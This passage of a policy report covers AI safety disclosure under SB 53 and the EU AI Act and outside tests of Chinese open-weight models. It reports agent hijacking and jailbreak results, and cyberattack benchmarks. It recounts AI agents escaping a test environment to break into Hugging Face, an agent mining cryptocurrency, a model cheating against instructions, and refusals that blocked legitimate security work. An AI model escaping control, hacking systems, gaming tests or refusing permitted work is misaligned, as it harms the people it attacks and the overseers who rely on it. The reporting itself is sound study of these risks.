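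That doubt was justified until recently. V4, Qwen 3.5 Max, GLM-5 and K3 came out in the year when the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring the duties. K3, the last of them, came out 17 days before that year ended.

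## What outside testers found in models with little developer documentation

Governments and security companies have tested several Chinese models that came without a safety report. Their results show fairly well how capable the models are at hacking and, more roughly, which requests they refuse, but provide much less information about biological weapons.

Most of the evidence comes from two government bodies: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISI has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

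### DeepSeek

In September 2025, CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some of them private, to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more hacking and software engineering tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model.

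The gap in security was much wider. CAISI used malicious instructions to try to divert AI agents from their tasks. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents on leading American models. In simulation, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or ran malware. R1-0528 also complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

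DeepSeek's technical report on R1 contained no safety tests. A business would want to know this before giving the model access to its email.

CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own benchmark results implied a gap of about two months, though its written estimate was three to six. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them used questions that developers were unlikely to have trained on. On one of these, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%. DeepSeek had reported near parity with Opus 4.6 on a standard coding benchmark.

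To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrows a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates the chance that the model solves the task as:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescales the abilities so that 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5 (3^2.3), so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4-Pro has an even chance of solving. The method assumes that one number captures a model's ability, so the score can't show whether a model that is mediocre overall is unusually good at virology.

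CAISI found V4-Pro less capable than DeepSeek's benchmarks suggested, which makes the missing danger tests slightly less worrying. But that evaluation didn't cover hijacking or refusals. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covered both, and DeepSeek's V4 seemed easier to hijack and jailbreak than GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model.

### Hacking tests of GLM-5.2, V4-Pro and Kimi K3

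In July 2026, AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public comparison of open-weight and closed models' hacking abilities. AISI tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks and gave each model five attempts at every task. The tasks ranged from problems for a technically minded beginner to ones for someone with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

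AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

AISI concluded that the open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. V4-Pro lagged further behind than this on long attacks. On the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new.

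AISI warns that nobody can infer other capabilities from these results. V4-Pro's scores support this warning, because its position changed considerably even between two kinds of hacking test, and a score in virology could differ much more.

Moonshot's models have improved quickly. In November 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40% of the exercises in Cybench, the same as DeepSeek V3.1, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was ahead of GLM-5.2 by July 2026. In The Last Ones, a multi-step attack on a test network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network has no active defenders, so this shows a threat to small, poorly defended organisations rather than to well-defended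 ones such as banks.

K3 did worse on a benchmark of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious result, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average.

An average score can understate the danger from a cheap model, because an attacker needs only one success. AISI estimates that a full run on the simulated network cost $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at advertised prices. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run, although repetition won't help if the model always fails at the same step.

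### Refusals and biology

GLM-5.2 has the most complete outside evaluation of the three, and the results show that a missing safety report can also hide a model's strengths. CAISI reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model. CAISI also tailored attacks to each model, and GLM-5.2 withstood them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.

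CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage, but never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks without any stated bad intent. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the benchmark, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The two findings are compatible if SaferAI's tasks had no stated malicious purpose.

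Refusing less also has benefits. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models refused to help.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not grade whether the answers were correct, so detailed but wrong answers would look as dangerous as sound laboratory advice. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on biology tasks, which suggests that many of the answers were useful. Neither result can replace testing whether the model helps real novices, as Anthropic has done with its own models.

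### What the developers and the laws would have told the public

Neither law required the developers to publish any of these results. V4-Pro and K3 probably used far too little training compute to fall under SB 53. CAISI put Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, about a fifth of the law's threshold for a large frontier developer. If its revenue keeps doubling every year, Z.ai will pass $500 million in 2028 and could have to publish a full report from 2029. Until then, if Z.ai trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, it would have to publish only the seven basic facts about it. In the EU, any safety report would go to the AI Office, and the public might not see any of it.

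The last column of the table assumes that SB 53 did cover the developer in full.

| Subject of the outside test | Comparable result from the developer | What SB 53 would have made public |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528, hijacking | None in the R1 technical report | Probably nothing |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, malicious requests | None in the R1 technical report | At most a conclusion about weapons and autonomous attacks |
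| DeepSeek V4-Pro, general ability | Benchmark scores, more favourable than CAISI's | Nothing |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | No dangerous-capability results | A conclusion about autonomous attacks |
| Z.ai GLM-5.2, hacking | None | A conclusion about autonomous attacks |
| Z.ai GLM-5.2, hijacking | None | Probably nothing |
| Z.ai GLM-5.2, sensitive biology questions | None | A conclusion about biological weapons |
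| Moonshot Kimi K3, hacking | Not assessed | A conclusion about autonomous attacks |

Even if SB 53 had covered all these developers, the public would often have learned less from the disclosures it requires than from outside tests. The law would have added the most information in biology, where outside testers have published fewer results than in other areas.

Z.ai was more open about its next flagship, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. It published several hacking scores, including one on which GLM-5.3 trailed Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, the benchmark built on browser flaws, and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Z.ai also delayed the release by two weeks for more safety testing.

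SB 53 probably doesn't cover Z.ai, so it can't easily explain this change, and the AI Act doesn't require developers to publish hacking scores. Z.ai may have wanted to impress customers, or may have been worried about misuse. Because Z.ai also began to publish more, the case that SB 53 influenced xAI is slightly weaker.

### What outsiders can and can't find out

With open weights, testers don't need the developer's cooperation. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro and ran them on its own servers, so neither company could see the questions, block the testers or change the model halfway through. Private companies can do the same. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, describes the firm running its own copy of the 750-billion-parameter model. The main obstacle is the cost of the hardware.

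K3 was harder to test because Moonshot had launched it but not yet released the weights. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited AISI and CAISI to a selection of tests. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark, and that estimate is less certain than their estimates for other models.

Outsiders can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals and then measure what it can do. CAISI didn't do this with GLM-5.2 and calls its refusal results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

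Even when a developer publishes a model's weights, outside testers can't tell how much data it was trained on, so they can't work out the training compute. They usually can't identify the data either. NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*, a catalogue page for Moonshot's earlier model, lists the method of collecting training data as undisclosed.

The security company Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 partly on output from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to questions about it, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Tests of the finished model can suggest such copying but can hardly prove it. The public summary of training content that the EU requires could settle the question, because developers must name in it any models on the EU market whose output they trained on.

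Outsiders also can't see what a developer knew before release. A company that found a serious danger and released the model anyway looks the same to them as one that never checked. They can't see internal use or incidents during training either. The public knows that Alibaba's experimental agent ROME mined cryptocurrency only because Alibaba's researchers wrote about it.

### How far to trust the tests

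CAISI is not a neutral tester of Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate them, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the 2025 results as a comparison of American and "adversary AI". CAISI also measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, which neither law would require a developer to report. Similarly, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment and recommends building an American alternative.

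CAISI's findings seem less partisan than the politics around them. The centre reported that V4-Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. NIST put GLM-5.3 about four months behind American systems in hacking, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The research group Epoch AI found a larger gap of six to seven months (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). A centre trying to exaggerate the American lead would be unlikely to report the smaller gap.

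In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers criticise the safeguards of GLM-5.3. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that criticism because it sells competing closed models. But the researchers also found that GLM-5.3 was nearly as good as Anthropic's own Mythos Preview at building working attacks, which doesn't help Anthropic sell a more expensive product.

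A more serious problem is that scores depend on how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities. AISI made no special effort to optimise the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower when CAISI omitted a prompt that Z.ai recommends. The security company A Security tested models using software that ran four agents together, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws, more than any closed model in the comparison. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* cautions that the result doesn't make Chinese models better in general.

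Scores can also be too high. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers had told it not to (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A correct answer from memory is weak evidence that the model could attack a system it had never seen.

Outside tests usually come after release. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 results 22 days after the model's release and its first R1 results about eight months after R1's. By then, a dangerous open-weight model could not have been recalled. K3 was a partial exception because AISI and CAISI published their findings four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. If a developer first offers a model as a service, outsiders have a chance to find dangers while the developer can still withhold the weights.

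## What regulators can do when a developer publishes nothing

Outside testers can show that a model is dangerous, but they can't make its developer publish anything. California's Attorney General and the European Commission can, if they prove that the law requires the developer to publish a document. The absence of a document is weak evidence of that, because a developer whose models fall below the thresholds may lawfully publish nothing about safety.

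### Penalties in California

SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, from a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document or report a critical safety incident, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according to the California Assembly analysis. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) adds that private citizens can't sue over a missing document.

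If a company with $2 billion in revenue publishes neither a framework nor a transparency report for its one new model, it has presumably committed two violations and would owe at most $2 million, or 0.1% of its revenue. The statute doesn't specify whether a violation counts again for each day it continues. If each violation counts only once, a company that fears what a safety report would reveal could treat the penalty as a business cost.

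A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less faces no penalty under SB 53, but it still has to publish the seven basic facts. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws in place, so the Attorney General might enforce that duty through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices. The penalties would be small. In a current case against OpenAI, the state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and 400 of those penalties would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. A court order to publish would be more useful than the money, though a company could object that the legislature chose to spare smaller developers.

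SB 53 doesn't require developers to register or assign any agency to look for missing reports, though journalists and competitors can check a company's website for them. Large developers that comply identify themselves to the Office of Emergency Services when they file their summaries of internal risk, but a regulator mainly needs to find the ones that don't file.

Employees are a more promising source, because some of them know how much compute a model used. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a suspected violation to the Attorney General. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

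SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer that publishes nothing because it does little safety work may have few such employees. The engineers who ran the training would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protections.

### Proving that the law covers a developer

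To win a case over a missing report, the Attorney General must show that the company trained, or began to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025) cites a projection of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, so the state may soon have many more developers to check.

A regulator who doesn't know a model's size can estimate its training compute from the developer's hardware, as outsiders can for Mistral's Large 4. A cluster of 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second reaches 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or less than 12 days. A company with a cluster that size could easily have crossed the threshold. But the same cluster may also serve customers and run hundreds of smaller experiments, and outsiders can't see how much of it one model used.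 The estimate gives the state a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't show that a model crossed the threshold.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can demand better evidence by issuing investigative subpoenas, as he did to OpenAI in September 2026, but SB 53 gives him no special access to training records. His office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). These hires could check whether a company's figures make sense.

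An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The Legislature removed that power and instead had the Department of Technology make annual recommendations. The department must weigh outside verification alongside simplicity, advance notice, consistency with federal and international thresholds, and comments from industry, academics and the open-source community.

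The statute doesn't rank these aims, and they conflict. An expert group convened by California's governor thought compute thresholds might be the "most attractive option", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Benchmark scores are easier for outsiders to verify than compute, but they can't be measured until the model exists. The department could keep the compute test and recommend that developers above some lower threshold publish an estimate of their training compute. That would solve much of the problem, but the legislature would have to make it mandatory.

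*Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists which companies the law should cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. It calls for California to build its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Both would help with a developer that publishes nothing, since a dangerous test result or a serious accident may be the first sign that the state should ask about the developer's compute.

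### The Commission's powers

The European Commission can question a developer without proving that its model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, because nearly every developer of a sizeable language model on the EU market has some duties as a provider. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, and require corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

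The European Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with turnover above €500 million. A company with $2 billion in revenue could be fined up to $60 million, thirty times the $2 million it would probably owe California for two missing documents.

The larger fine doesn't make a public safety report more likely, because EU law usually doesn't require one.

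| | California, SB 53 | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| No public safety report | Violation by a large frontier developer | Usually no violation |
| No public summary of training content | Not covered | Violation |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| Getting documents | Subpoena under the Attorney General's general powers | Mandatory information request |
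| Testing the model | No power | Access for evaluation |
| Taking the model off the market | No power | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Bringing in a model below the compute threshold | Only by amending the law | Designation by the Commission |

The Commission's information requests can also help it detect models with systemic risk that providers failed to report. If a provider discloses how much compute it used to train a model, officials can tell whether it should have notified them. A provider that refuses to answer or supplies a false figure risks a fine for that alone. If the figure remains in doubt, the Commission can test the model and designate it as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities.

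Officials can do this for only a limited number of models. Some months before the powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 safety staff.

### Foreign developers of open-weight models

These powers are weakest against a developer that has no office in the EU and has already released its weights. Suppose a company in Beijing offers an open-weight model to European businesses and never publishes a summary of its training content. If the model qualifies for the open-source exemption, the company doesn't need a representative in the EU, so the Commission has to write to the company in China, which may not reply.

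The Commission could then impose a fine. For a company the size of Z.ai, which had revenue of about $105 million in 2025, the maximum is the fixed €15 million, more than a seventh of that revenue, compared with 3% for Google. But the Commission would struggle to collect the fine from a company with no European assets, unless the company wanted to keep selling in Europe.

Withdrawing the model would also have a limited effect. The developer could delete its own download page, but other people would still have copies and could post them elsewhere. A European cloud service might continue to offer the model. A company that only hosts a model doesn't become its provider, so the Commission couldn't fine the cloud service for the missing summary, even if it were a well-known company with local offices and a bank account.

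A developer that also sells its own chatbot or charges for access has more to lose. It would be easier to sue in California if, as Mondaq expects, the state applies SB 53 to companies selling AI products there.

When a model's weights are open, the Commission can test it without the developer's help and use the results to designate it as a model with systemic risk. The developer would then have to assess the model's risks and appoint a representative in the EU, although it could ignore those duties as easily as the earlier ones.

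### Enforcement by December 2026

As of December 2026, no regulator is known to have penalised a developer under either law for a missing report. The main steps were a round of questions from the Commission and a Californian lawsuit over how OpenAI tested its models.

In late August the Commission took its first regulatory step under the AI Act, sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. It asked about safety, security and how the companies train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

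The Commission didn't name the recipients. Its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said some providers didn't receive requests because officials had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission confirmed recent contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity, but *More than 30 AI companies were covered by the European Commission's first inspections* reports that the Commission wouldn't say whether either had received a formal request.

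Only twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, so many of the recipients have probably never published one, and the requests may have reached several of the developers that disclose least. But the answers go to the Commission, and the public may learn nothing from them unless a fine follows. A case over training data seems the most likely, since anyone can see whether a developer has published its summary. According to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*, the Commission indicated in January that it was willing to fine companies if necessary.

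#### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta announced the Californian case on 16 November in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). It concerns an attack in July, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

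The case is partly about disclosure. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI replied that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has tested the allegations yet.

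SB 53's incident rules may not cover many of those 80 events. A model escaping control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. Deception by a model to get around its developer's monitoring counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. These limits may explain why Bonta chose broader laws, although a claim of unlawful business practices can also rest on a violation of another statute, including SB 53.

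California seems to have had trouble getting answers from OpenAI even with a subpoena. In its complaint, the state accuses the company of supplying "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. The quotation comes from CyberScoop by way of The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. A developer that publishes nothing could be even harder to investigate, because the state would have no public documents to compare with the developer's answers.

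OpenAI had published more about safety than most of its competitors, so the case does little about the developers that published least. It could discourage voluntary disclosure, because a company that makes no claims about its precautions gives the state fewer statements to challenge as misleading. SB 53 reduces this advantage of staying silent by requiring large frontier developers to describe their precautions. xAI's late model card for Grok 4.20 would be a more direct test of the duty to publish, if the model is large enough for SB 53 to cover it.

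### Federal pre-emption

Federal law does not appear to have displaced SB 53. Congress considered a ten-year ban on most state and local AI laws in 2025 but didn't pass it. That November, a coalition of 36 attorneys general, including Bonta, opposed a similar provision proposed for the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. A year later, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still described California as implementing SB 53.

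SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal incident reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's, but it can't do the same for the safety reports that developers must publish. If Congress overrides state laws on frontier AI, California could lose the $1 million penalty but keep its general unfair competition law, depending on the statute's wording.

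### Changes that developers don't announce

A developer can also publish a framework and later weaken it. The Attorney General can penalise a large developer for breaking its framework, but not for ignoring a promise it has already removed from it. SB 53 therefore requires the developer to publish any materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days of the change.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much readers can learn about such changes from the companies' own accounts. Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions at seven of the developers. A change counted as material if it affected a commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequences, who had to carry it out, or what the company would disclose. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's changelog or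 announcement would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

Eight of the revisions came with some account, and they contained 392 material changes. The companies didn't mention 118 of these and described another 134 only in general terms, which gives two rates:

- not mentioned at all: 118 ÷ 392 = 30%
- not fully identified: (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%

The table shows the revisions that companies published after SB 53 took effect.

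| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Fully identified | General terms only | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
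| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | 24 | No account | No account | No account |

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies failed to fully identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as a substantial acceleration of AI research, such as a doubling, over the rates of 2020 to 2024. It changed the comparison to "historical rates", dropped the example of a doubling, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

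xAI is the most striking case. Zhu found no changelog or announcement for any of its four revisions, including the one in June 2026 that removed both numerical limits. That makes it less likely that xAI published a fuller justification than the brief remark in its introduction. If xAI is a large frontier developer, it owed the public one by the end of July, and this is probably the clearest known candidate for a penalty over a missing document.

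The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Zhu did the coding with several versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study, and no second person checked it independently. The coders often disagreed about whether a company had identified a change fully or only in general terms, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%. Counting whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments lowers the two rates to 20% and 49%. SB 53 also applies its materiality test to the framework as a whole, so many of the smaller changes might not need a justification on their own.

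The 30-day duty doesn't seem to have made companies more open about changes. They left 60% of material changes unidentified or only partly identified in three revisions before 2026, and 67% in five revisions afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect, but its wording makes a weak effect plausible. A company has to explain why it changed its framework, but it can give a page of general reasons without listing the changes. SB 53 also doesn't require it to keep the old version online for comparison. Anthropic publishes a changelog for its compliance framework but has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

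Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A redline, which marks all the differences between two versions, would meet this requirement and takes almost no effort to produce. When Anthropic made a small revision with five material changes, the redline showed all five, but the written accounts published with it did not fully identify two of them. A redline is less useful when a company rewrites the whole document, as xAI did in June, because nearly every line would be marked. Readers of xAI's new version would need the list to find the two missing limits.
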